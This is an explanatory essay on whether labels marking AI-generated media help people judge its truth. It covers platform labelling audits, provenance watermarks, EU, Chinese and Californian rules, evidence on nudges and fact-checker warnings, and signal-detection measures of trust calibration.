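# Do warning labels help people calibrate their trust in AI-generated content?

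## What labels on AI-generated content are and who must show them

An AI label is a visible notice that artificial intelligence made or altered an image, video, sound recording or text. For example, a TikTok video labeled "Contains AI-generated media" might show brown water running through a town while a narrator reports that a dam has burst. The label is only a nudge, so viewers can still watch the video, believe it and share it.

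An AI label on a clip of a dam bursting also leaves open whether the dam burst. A local news page may have used an AI clip because nobody filmed the real flood, or someone may have invented the event. So the practical question about labels is whether they help people trust what is true and doubt what is false. People may instead swap one surface clue for another, judging the clip by its label rather than by how real it looks.

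Labels of this kind have spread quickly. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. All four now let creators label their own posts and also add some labels automatically. A review of 40 popular platforms from spring 2025, which the audit cites, found that only 18 included labelling in their policies.

### How an item gets its label

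The simplest route is for the creator to declare AI-generated content by ticking a box at upload, which prompts the platform to show a notice. On Instagram and TikTok, where the auditors could tell which route a label came from, roughly 40% of labels came from creators. This route depends on creators being honest and understanding the rules, and someone who means to deceive has an obvious reason not to tick the box.

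Many AI tools add provenance data, a record of their involvement, to the files they produce. This record may be in the metadata (descriptive data attached to the file), often in a format called C2PA or Content Credentials. It may also be an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID, a pattern in the content that software can detect but people cannot see. When someone uploads a file, the platform checks for these signals and adds a label if it finds one.

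A machine-readable signal added by an AI tool is good evidence that content is AI-generated, but it is easy to lose, and platforms do not always check for it. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Of the 17 files, 15 carried such signals. The researchers posted them from empty accounts, and a day later the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads. TikTok says it checks for C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, which both had it. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original signals were gone, except for those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read. Only TikTok consistently recorded its own label in the file. A clip that someone saves from one platform and posts on another can therefore lack much of the evidence that it is AI-generated.

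The remaining method is detection, in which software judges from the content itself whether AI made it. A detector can catch files that have lost their machine-readable signals, but it gives an estimate rather than a record like provenance data, and it can miss AI-generated content or flag human work. YouTube rolled out an internal detection system in May 2026. Creators may remove a label based only on this system, but not one based on more reliable signals, which seems fair given the difference in reliability. In the upload test, YouTube also labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal, so something other than provenance data must have prompted the label.

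People cannot easily check whether a platform has labeled a post correctly. Three of the auditors, all experienced with AI content, examined 500 posts by eye. Five of the posts carried a platform's AI label even though the auditors found no clear signs of AI in them. Either the platform had better evidence or it made a mistake, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### The labels on four platforms

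The wording below is what Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded in August 2026. Platforms change these designs often.

| Platform | Wording of the notice | Who applies it | What creators must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info" on the post | Creator or platform | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images |
| | "Likely made with AI", in the post description only | Platform | |
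| | "AI creator", an optional label for a whole account | Creator | |
| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated" | Creator | Realistic-looking scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited |
| | "Contains AI-generated media" | Platform | |
| X | "Made with AI" | Creator or platform | Nothing, though X prohibits some kinds of synthetic media |
| | "Made with Grok Imagine", for output of X's own AI tool | Platform | |
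| YouTube | "AI" beside an information sign | Creator or platform | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered |
| | "Made with AI", in the post description only | Platform | |

Some of these notices are easy to miss. TikTok and X put every label on the post itself, but only 60% of the audited labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. To see the rest, a viewer had to open the description, which takes one or two clicks.

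The labels also differ in how much viewers can learn from them. On TikTok, the wording shows whether the creator or the platform applied the label. YouTube sometimes adds where the information came from, such as "Info from OpenAI". X's label is not clickable and comes with no explanation.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it. Deployers (the people and organisations that use those systems professionally) must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The disclosure must be clear and appear no later than people's first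 exposure to the content. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark to meet this duty, because viewers cannot see a machine-readable mark.

Providers whose systems were already on the market got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to meet the marking duty. Nobody has to label deepfakes from before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms.

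The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and that somebody could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, extend "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist, so a flood in an invented town would qualify but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

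The largest gap is personal use. The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the European Commission's examples include deepfakes that such people post on social media. Conventus Law noted that an earlier draft would not have exempted someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise his policies. Under the final text, an influencer who regularly earns money from posting has to label the flood clip, but a teenager who makes the same clip for fun does not. The company behind the AI tool must mark the file in both cases.

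The platform that distributes the clip is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not oblige it to label anything. Platforms fall under the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for instance to elections or public security. Article 35(1)(k) of that act lists measures they might take, including making realistic generated or manipulated content distinguishable through "prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to flag such content themselves. This provision is broader than the AI Act because it covers fakes made with Photoshop or game software as well as with AI. It is also weaker, because the platform must respond to the risk in a reasonable, proportionate and effective way, but labels are only one option for doing so. The Commission's 2024 election guidance recommends labels that stay in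 place when people re-share a post.

The Commission has also tried to make labels look alike. Its voluntary Code of Practice of June 2026 comes with free icons. According to Agence Europe, one is for deepfakes, one for content generated entirely by AI and one for content partly altered by AI. The law firm Slaughter and May says that deployers who sign up to the Code use the EU icon or an equivalent. The firm also complained that the Code leaves key questions about social media unanswered.

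China's rules require more of platforms. The Cyberspace Administration's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add both visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If a platform has only the uploader's word, the notice says the content is "possibly" AI-generated, and if it has only its own detection, the notice says "suspected". The wording therefore shows viewers how strong the evidence is, which labels on Western platforms mostly do not.

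Like the EU's law, California's AI Transparency Act applies first to companies that run large image, video and audio generators. They must embed hidden provenance data, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the act to large platforms. From January 2027, they must check the files they distribute for provenance data and let users see it.

### What lawmakers and users expect of labels

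The European Commission says the EU rules are meant to reduce impersonation, deception and fraud, help people make informed decisions, and protect trust in the information they find.

These aims can conflict, because a notice that made people doubt everything would reduce both deception and trust. The European Commission comes closest to addressing this when it discusses the rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI. Its page of questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says that people who know they are dealing with an AI system can "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". Calibration is a more demanding goal than awareness, because trust must move in the right direction for each item.

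Users also say they want labels. *8 in 10 Korean social media users want AI content labels* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Opensurvey of 900 people in South Korea who use YouTube, Instagram or TikTok. Of these, 85.6% wanted platforms to disclose whether AI made a piece of content, and 54.1% called this absolutely necessary. Support was nearly the same among users of each platform.

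Respondents gave several reasons: half (49.9%) found AI content artificial or awkward, 39% questioned whether the information in it was factual, and 33.8% felt deceived when creators did not disclose their use of AI. Many (37.8%) also wanted disclosure of which parts of a post used AI. An AI label lets people who are annoyed by synthetic video scroll past it, but it was not designed to help people judge whether the information is factual.

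### AI labels and veracity warnings

A veracity warning, which marks an item as false, disputed or misleading, would address that worry. Before attaching one, someone has to check whether the claim is true, as a fact-checker does. An AI label requires only knowledge of how the file was made. Software can often provide that information, which is a large part of why AI labels appeal to platforms that handle enormous numbers of posts.

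An AI label and a warning that content is misleading often belong on different items. The European Commission's examples of texts that need an AI label include an AI-written message in which a meteorological institute warns citizens of a storm, unless a person has reviewed it. The message needs the label even though it may be accurate and urgent. A genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago, reposted as this morning's news, is misleading but gets no AI label because no AI was involved. A politician's speech fabricated with AI would deserve both notices.

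Some of the confusion comes from the law itself. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that falsely appears "authentic or truthful", which the Commission's guidelines treat as separate properties. Authenticity concerns the source of the content and how it came to exist, while truthfulness concerns whether it represents the facts correctly. Either kind of false appearance can bring content under the definition, but the deployer has to disclose only that the content is artificial. A deployer who labels the clip of the burst dam as artificial has therefore complied with Article 50, even if the label doesn't say whether a dam really burst.

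Platforms also apply AI labels to content that is not a deepfake. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts by eye and found 177 with generated or manipulated visuals, of which only 75 met the legal criteria for a deepfake. About a third of the others were illustrations, infographics and similar graphics. An "AI info" or "Made with AI" label can appear on both a harmless drawing and forged war footage, and viewers can't tell from the wording which is meant to fool them.

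Text on matters of public interest is a partial exception. It needs no label if a person has reviewed it, which must include checking its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI label on a European news article is therefore weak evidence that nobody did this checking, because publishers may label articles they have reviewed and may fail to label ones they haven't.

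## Labels as nudges: warnings, disclosures, defaults and friction

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) summarise the definition: a nudge seeks to change behaviour systematically by altering the setting in which people choose, without financial incentives or significant restrictions. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but ending cake sales is not, because it removes an option.

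An AI label in the corner of a video seems to fit this definition easily. But platforms can do much more than that, and some of what they do under the heading of labelling fits less well.

### Which designs preserve choice

Suppose a platform puts a small "AI" label on the clip of the burst dam. Viewers can easily ignore the label, so it clearly preserves choice. It may not be a nudge, though, because a nudge has to aim at changing behaviour. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that a platform labelling all AI content, misleading or not, might only want to tell viewers how the content was made, without affecting what they share. That would be plain disclosure. The EU's labelling duty goes further, because its stated aims include reducing deception and fraud.

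The platform could instead blur the clip until the viewer clicks through a notice. This still preserves choice as long as the click is quick and everyone can make it, since the definition allows small burdens. One click for one clip is trivial, but a click for every third post in an evening's scrolling is a nuisance, and having to log in or prove one's age would shut some people out. Behavioural scientists call friction that makes things needlessly hard "sludge", and the difference between sludge and a helpful pause is a matter of degree.

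A filter that hides AI content by default lets users change the setting but not choose whether to watch each clip. Users who know about the filter and can switch it off in a few seconds lose very little, but users who have never heard of it cannot decide to watch the dam clip, because nothing shows them that it exists. Whether the filter counts as a nudge therefore depends mainly on whether the platform tells people about it and how easy the switch is to find.

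The hardest case is a label that also lowers the clip's ranking without the user's knowledge. On a literal reading, this also counts as a nudge, since the clip is still on the platform and anyone who looks up the account can find it. The platform could add that no feed order is neutral, because something has to come first. But people scrolling a feed mostly choose among the posts that appear in it, so a post that never appears is hardly an option for them, and they cannot undo a change they don't know about.

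In a 2009 critique that Bruns and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that most nudges are acceptable only if people keep control of their behaviour, which requires that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". The visible label meets this transparency requirement but the hidden demotion does not, so it makes sense to treat them as two interventions, even if one decision by the platform triggers both. The distinction also matters in practice, because a platform that both labels and demotes posts cannot tell whether a drop in sharing occurred because the label changed anyone's mind or because fewer people saw the posts.

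The evidence so far does not support Bovens's other suspicion, that nudges "work best in the dark", which would give platforms a reason not to disclose them. Bruns and colleagues pooled 117 effect sizes from 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with covert ones. Disclosure made the nudges somewhat more effective at changing behaviour and had no clear effect on people's perceptions and intentions. However, 88% of the effects concerned defaults, only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online setting, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only studies that also had a control group without a nudge. So a platform can probably announce a default filter without ruining its effect, but these studies provide little evidence about ranking.

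### How warnings, defaults and friction work

A warning adds information or draws attention to it. As Wittenberg and colleagues note, people often struggle to tell whether AI made an image, so an AI label can give them a fact they could not have worked out on their own. A veracity warning gives them information about whether a claim is true, but neither kind of label works if people don't notice it.

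Warnings can also affect behaviour without affecting belief. Someone may believe a post marked "false" but not share it for fear of looking foolish. If researchers measure only sharing, they will count this as a success, although the person is no better informed.

A default works differently, because it has an effect even on people who never think about it. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, distinguish three mechanisms:

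- Ease, or inertia: keeping the default takes no effort. Many users would never open the settings to find an AI filter, whatever they think of AI content.
- Endorsement: people take the default as a recommendation. If the platform hides AI clips unless told otherwise, users may infer that such clips are not worth watching.
- Endowment: the default becomes the reference point against which people judge the alternative. To someone used to a feed without AI clips, switching the filter off feels like letting something in.

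Only endorsement gives the user anything like information, namely the platform's opinion of AI content in general. Bruns and colleagues list further explanations from the experimental literature. For example, people may read a default as a social norm or as an attempt to persuade them. Seeing it as persuasion could make some people do the opposite.

Requiring a click to watch a blurred clip of a dam bursting interrupts scrolling and gives viewers a moment in which they could ask whether the dam really burst. It also makes watching take slightly more effort, so some people will move on without watching. Both effects reduce views, so counting views can't separate them. A better test is to add the same friction to true and false posts and compare how often people share them. If the pause makes people think, they should share fewer false posts and about as many true ones as before, whereas if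 the click only adds effort, they should share less of both.

Changing how much effort a choice takes can affect behaviour more than providing information does. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis of healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than interventions such as nutrition labelling. Food is very different from news, but the finding is a reason for caution about designs that combine information with added effort, such as a blurred clip with a notice on it. If the blurred clip outperforms a plain label, the extra effect may come entirely from the blur.

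### Steering, informing and teaching

Writers on nudging often distinguish nudges that bypass reflection, such as defaults, from educative nudges, such as warnings, reminders and disclosures, which give people something to reflect on. AI labels seem educative. This matters ethically because an intervention that people can reason about is easier to defend than one that works only if they don't notice it.

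*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it steers them towards, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. The usual theory is that nudges act on automatic thinking while information and incentives act on deliberate thinking. According to the review, this theory "has fared poorly under scrutiny".

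This suggests that calling an AI label "educative" describes what the label offers, not what viewers do with it. The same "AI" label on the dam clip may lead one viewer to look for a news report, while another scrolls past without a thought. It also suggests that labels may work best for people who already dislike AI content, such as the South Korean users in Lee's survey who found it artificial. There is less reason to expect a label to sway someone who likes the clip and wants it to be true.

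Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted boosts with nudges in a 2017 paper. As *Emotion Beyond Bias* explains, nudges act on the environment in which people choose, while boosts target people's own competences. A short lesson on how to check whether other news outlets or the local authority have reported a flood would be a boost. It would help with the labelled AI clip, with a copy that has lost its label, and with the genuine photograph from ten years ago that no AI label covers, whereas a label helps only where it appears. But a boost requires time and effort from people who opened the app to relax, and the skill does no good if they don't use it.

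The same review predicts that nudges will work better for behaviours that need only one decision, such as joining a pension plan, than for those that need a new decision each time, such as taking medicine. It acknowledges that nobody has tested this. If the prediction is right, labels are less likely to improve people's judgement, because every new clip needs judging. Setting up a filter takes only one decision, but it spares people from judging clips without making them better at it.

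### What nudges achieve on average

The best-known estimate of how well nudges work comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications. The average effect was d = 0.43, meaning that behaviour differed by 0.43 standard deviations between groups with and without a nudge.

Journals and researchers favour studies that find an effect. If studies that find no effect go unpublished, the average of the published studies is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of how this bias works and gives the most weight to those that best predict the data. The average effect fell to d = 0.04. Their results for different kinds of nudge are as follows.

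| Kind of nudge | Average d before correction | Average d after correction | Is there an average effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence against |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence against |

The row for information matters most here. Lab Manager, reporting on the original study, gives the Nutri-Score labels on food packets as an example of this kind of nudge. In the reanalysis, the data on information nudges were about 34 times as likely if the average effect is zero as if it is not. For all nudges together, the data fitted both possibilities about equally well. So "no evidence" in the paper's title is accurate for nudges overall, but it is not proof that they do nothing. When Maier and colleagues used only the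 most precise result from each study, they found weak evidence for a small overall effect (d = 0.11), but none for information nudges.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the reanalysis uses one average to describe very different interventions. If apples make people healthier and oranges make them ill, the average effect of fruit can be zero even though both fruits have an effect. The blog also disputes the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve centres near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Yet about 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the models have to assume that the missing failures went unpublished. Perhaps most nudges instead do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire, but the data alone cannot show which account is right.

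This is a good objection to the conclusion that nudges never work, but Maier and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They found that effects varied within nearly every category and wrote that some nudges might be effective. The blog's alternative figure is less helpful. Replication Index calculates that, in Maier and colleagues' own model, the nudges with a positive true effect average d = 0.26. But with effects this widely spread (a standard deviation of about 0.3), the positive ones would average about 0.24 even if nudges were as likely to hurt as to help. A platform designing a new label doesn't know in advance whether it will help or hurt.

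Larger syntheses do not resolve the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes one by Hu and colleagues (2025) that combines 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was d = 0.27. One method of correcting for bias left it almost unchanged, while another reduced it to nearly zero. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled nudges with incentives and boosts, and their average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. They add that even small effects can matter across whole populations, which is true of platforms with a billion users. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a negative conclusion about climate measures after a similar correction.

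Governments provide a cleaner test because they run large trials and record the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained all 126 randomised trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas in public services. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

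One doubtful study raises the academic average from 6.4 points to 8.7. Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, singled out this experiment, in which shoppers learned that organic and regular bananas cost the same. The organic share apparently rose from 25% to 76%, but the experimenters had not randomly assigned shoppers to see the message or not.

Even 1.4 points may be slightly too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the nudge units' results in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* and found that models with some selective reporting fitted them better than models without it, by about three to one in the most flexible comparison. The missing results seemed to be mainly those where a nudge backfired. The researchers call this suggestive, not conclusive. The possibility still makes the results harder to apply to labels, because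 a finding that a label made people trust the wrong things is the kind that would go unreported.

These numbers don't predict how well AI labels will work. The studies mostly measured what people did, such as what they ate or whether they enrolled in a programme, whereas a label is partly meant to change what people believe. A label on the dam clip could correct a viewer's belief without changing the viewer's behaviour. The numbers are still a reason to start with low expectations, and anyone who claims that a short label will change what millions of people share needs good evidence from that setting.

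### How strongly defaults steer people

Defaults have a much better record than information. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out designs, where people get the option unless they decline it, with opt-in designs, where they must ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, opt-out designs raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

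The results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten and a negative effect in two. It worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people took it as a recommendation or as the status quo. The researchers found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average, but cautioned that one of their checks is unreliable when results differ this much. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects, so 27 points is probably too much to expect in a new setting. Defaults are still the nudge with the strongest evidence, and even some sharp critics of nudge research make an exception for them.

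It is harder to say whether a default gives people what they want. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it was not. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. The default to donate therefore gave nearly the same result as asking people, while the default not to donate held back many who would have said yes. Comparing only the two defaults would show the 40-point gap, but not which default was closer to what people chose when asked.

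If a filter for AI content is on by default and most users leave it on, they may dislike AI clips or may never have seen the switch. A platform could find out by asking new users whether they want the filter, with neither answer ticked in advance. This would also preserve choice, arguably better than any default does.

### Warnings from fact-checkers

Among well-studied interventions, fact-checkers' warnings are the most similar to AI labels, and they work. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Participants were randomly assigned to see either no warnings or warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. The warnings were effective even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Martel and Rand measured this trust with a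 scale they had first validated on 1,000 people. Wittenberg and colleagues, summarizing the wider literature, also conclude that such warnings generally reduce belief in false content and willingness to share it.

The result for distrustful people is surprising, because one might expect them to ignore the warning or even believe the post more. The warning may make them look at the post more critically, whoever wrote it, or they may worry about their reputation. Some may also say they distrust fact-checkers because their political side does, without strongly distrusting them. Only the first explanation clearly means better judgement.

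Information nudges have no effect on average, but these warnings work, probably because their task is easier. A Nutri-Score label has to compete with taste, price and habit before it changes what someone buys. A warning on a news post addresses whether the post is true, just as participants are considering that question. The average for information nudges covers many different tasks, and this one is unusually favourable.

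It may also matter who gives the warning. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. In a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, warnings from fact-checkers were broadly better at stopping people from sharing false stories than warnings attributed to news media, the public or AI. AI labels usually come from the creator or the platform, neither of which has the standing of an independent checker.

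The more important difference is which posts carry the notice. In Martel and Rand's experiments, the warnings appeared on false posts. When every labelled post is false, people become more accurate just by believing labelled posts less. AI labels also appear on accurate items, and if they lower belief in true and false items by the same amount, people judge the false ones more accurately but the true ones less so. Although the success of fact-checkers' warnings is good evidence that people respond to notices, it is therefore poor evidence that AI labels make them more accurate.

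### Freedom of choice and better judgement

Wittenberg and colleagues say labels might appeal because they can fill gaps in people's knowledge and leave people in control of what they consume. These are separate advantages, because people can keep that control without any improvement in what they believe or why they believe it.

A measure can leave people free to choose without making them better informed, and vice versa. A correct warning on the invented dam story informs viewers and leaves them free to share it. If the platform mistakenly puts the same warning on a genuine evacuation notice, viewers are just as free, but some of them may stay in a house that is about to flood. Viewers can switch off a filter that hides the invented story, but the filter teaches them nothing about dams or AI. If the platform deletes the story, it removes a choice but may still reduce false beliefs.

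AI labels preserve choice, so people who value that freedom have a reason to prefer them to bans, but we shouldn't expect labels to make people better at telling a real flood from an invented one just because they preserve choice.

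## What calibrated trust means and how a label could produce it

Leaving people free to choose doesn't guarantee that they judge well, so AI labels need a separate standard of success. The European Commission refers to calibrating trust, which could serve as that standard. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls.

### Trust that matches reliability

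*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting the system more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust.

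Trusting automation too much or too little can have bad consequences. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

For a social media post, the likelihood that its claim is true takes the place of a machine's capability. Suppose 72% of the posts in a feed are true. A viewer who gave every post a 72% chance of being true would be right on average but could not tell a real flood from an invented one. That viewer's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. They also want trust to be specific to a function or situation. This is difficult with AI labels because the same notice appears on drawings,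 news clips and forgeries.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a further condition from this literature, that a system's trustworthiness has to cause people's trust in it. Someone who doubts the clip of the burst dam because they doubt everything may happen to be right, but their trust isn't calibrated. Researchers therefore usually vary how trustworthy a system is and check whether people's reliance changes accordingly. For labels, this means showing people both true and false posts.

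Later research has concentrated on reliance, because what people do is easier to observe than what they feel. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that people can rely on an adviser they don't trust, for instance when following a bank adviser still seems the best option. They consider reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. To measure this, they ask people for an answer before the advice and again afterwards. They count how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resist wrong advice. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the advice changed someone's mind or matched what they already thought.

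Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten looked only at whether people's final decisions followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured how far the AI dominated people's decisions, for better or worse. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that people's ratings of their own trust do not necessarily show whether they rely on AI appropriately. A survey in which users say that labels make them more careful would therefore be weak evidence that labels work.

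### Why doubting more is not judging better

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Greater distrust is not the right goal either, because a viewer who believes nothing will ignore a real evacuation notice as well as a fake flood report. Trusting people are not necessarily easy to fool. In one experiment Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while the others noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

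A related mistake is to measure only how well people do on false items. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues give an example from police work in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. Witnesses pick out fewer innocent people when they see the people in a line-up one at a time than when they see them all together. Showing the line-up one person at a time mainly makes witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone, but some researchers concluded that it was the better method.

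Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates the two effects. It needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of true posts that people judge to be true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false posts that they judge to be true. From these come a measure of discernment, d′, and a measure of response bias, c:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

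The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. The measures d′ and c can be pictured using two overlapping bell curves, one showing how true the true posts seem to people and the other how true the false posts seem. The distance between the curves is d′, and the threshold c is how true a post has to seem before people believe it. A positive c means that people lean towards calling posts false.

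Suppose two groups of people judge the same posts, some true and some false, and only one group sees an AI label on them.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts believed (hits) | 60% | 50% |
| False posts believed (false alarms) | 30% | 22% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| c | 0.14 | 0.39 |

People who see the label reject 78% of the false posts instead of 70%, so testing only false posts would make the label look successful. But they also believe fewer of the true ones. Their d′ is practically unchanged, and the gap between belief in true and false posts shrinks from 30 to 28 percentage points, so the label has made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. For this kind of reason, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend judging interventions by how well people discern between true and false content in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation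 Interventions Work*.

In a feed where four out of five posts are false, the shift toward strictness in the table raises the share of posts that people judge correctly from 68% to 72%. Where four out of five are true, it lowers the share from 62% to 56%. So whether a label should make people more cautious depends on how often the posts that carry it are false.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for AI advice in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People can make worse decisions because they follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. Someone who misjudges the AI's accuracy may only need to learn how accurate it is, but someone who follows it in the wrong cases may need a reason to examine each case more closely.

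The main assumption behind the formulas is that the two bell curves are equally wide. Batailler and colleagues acknowledge that other models exist but point out that comparing raw percentages involves assumptions too.

### When origin is evidence

Knowing that AI made a post helps people judge its truth only if AI posts are false more or less often than other posts. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, every AI-made post carries a label and no other post does.

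| | AI-made (labelled) | Human-made (unlabelled) | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| False posts | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Chance that a post is false | 60% | 20% | 28% |

Without labels, a viewer who knows nothing else about a post should give it a 28% chance of being false. With labels, the chance becomes 60% for a labelled post and 20% for an unlabelled one. The label is informative because it appears on 43% of the false posts but only 11% of the true ones. Cue validity is how well a cue, such as this label, predicts truth in a particular environment.

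If 28% of the AI posts and 28% of the human posts were false, a post would have a 28% chance of being false with or without the label. The label would still be accurate about who made each post, but it wouldn't help readers judge whether the post was true, and anyone who trusted labelled posts less would be making a mistake.

In the first feed, even a crude use of the label helps a little. Someone who believed every unlabelled post and rejected every labelled one would be right about 760 posts, wrongly rejecting 80 true posts and accepting 160 false ones. Someone who believed everything would be right about 720. More than half of the false posts in this feed are human-made, so even a perfect AI label would not expose them.

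A more sensible viewer would keep looking at the content but be stricter with labelled posts and more relaxed about the rest. Suppose such a viewer starts out believing 60% of true posts and 30% of false ones, as in the earlier example. Once labels appear, the viewer believes 40% of the true and 15% of the false posts that carry one, and 70% of the true and 40% of the false posts that don't. Within each group, d′ is still about 0.78, so the viewer is no better at examining content. The results over the whole feed depend on what is in it:

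| | True posts believed | False posts believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before labels | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| With labels, in the feed of 1,000 posts | 67% | 29% | 0.98 |
| With labels, if AI-made and human-made posts are equally common and half of each are false | 55% | 27.5% | 0.72 |

In the feed of 1,000 posts, the viewer believes more of the true posts and slightly fewer of the false ones just by using the label. Relying on a surface clue can therefore help calibrate trust, if the clue is valid and people give it the right weight. Batailler and colleagues suggest that a source's credibility may affect people's threshold without improving their ability to tell true from false by content. The example is consistent with this, since d′ stays the same within each group. But when sources differ in reliability, adjusting the threshold for each source improves discernment across the whole feed.

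In the last row of the table, the viewer behaves in exactly the same way, but discernment falls because the label is now uninformative. This matters for experiments because whoever chooses the posts also fixes the label's validity. Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, used six posts of each of four kinds (true or false, with an AI-made or human-made image), so the label was unrelated to whether a post was true. This design is good for testing whether people treat an AI label as a verdict on the claim. But we can't infer from the slightly lower d′ among people who saw labels (0.41 against 0.47) what would happen in a feed where AI posts are false more often. An experiment in which every AI post is false would make AI labels look as useful as fact-checkers' warnings.

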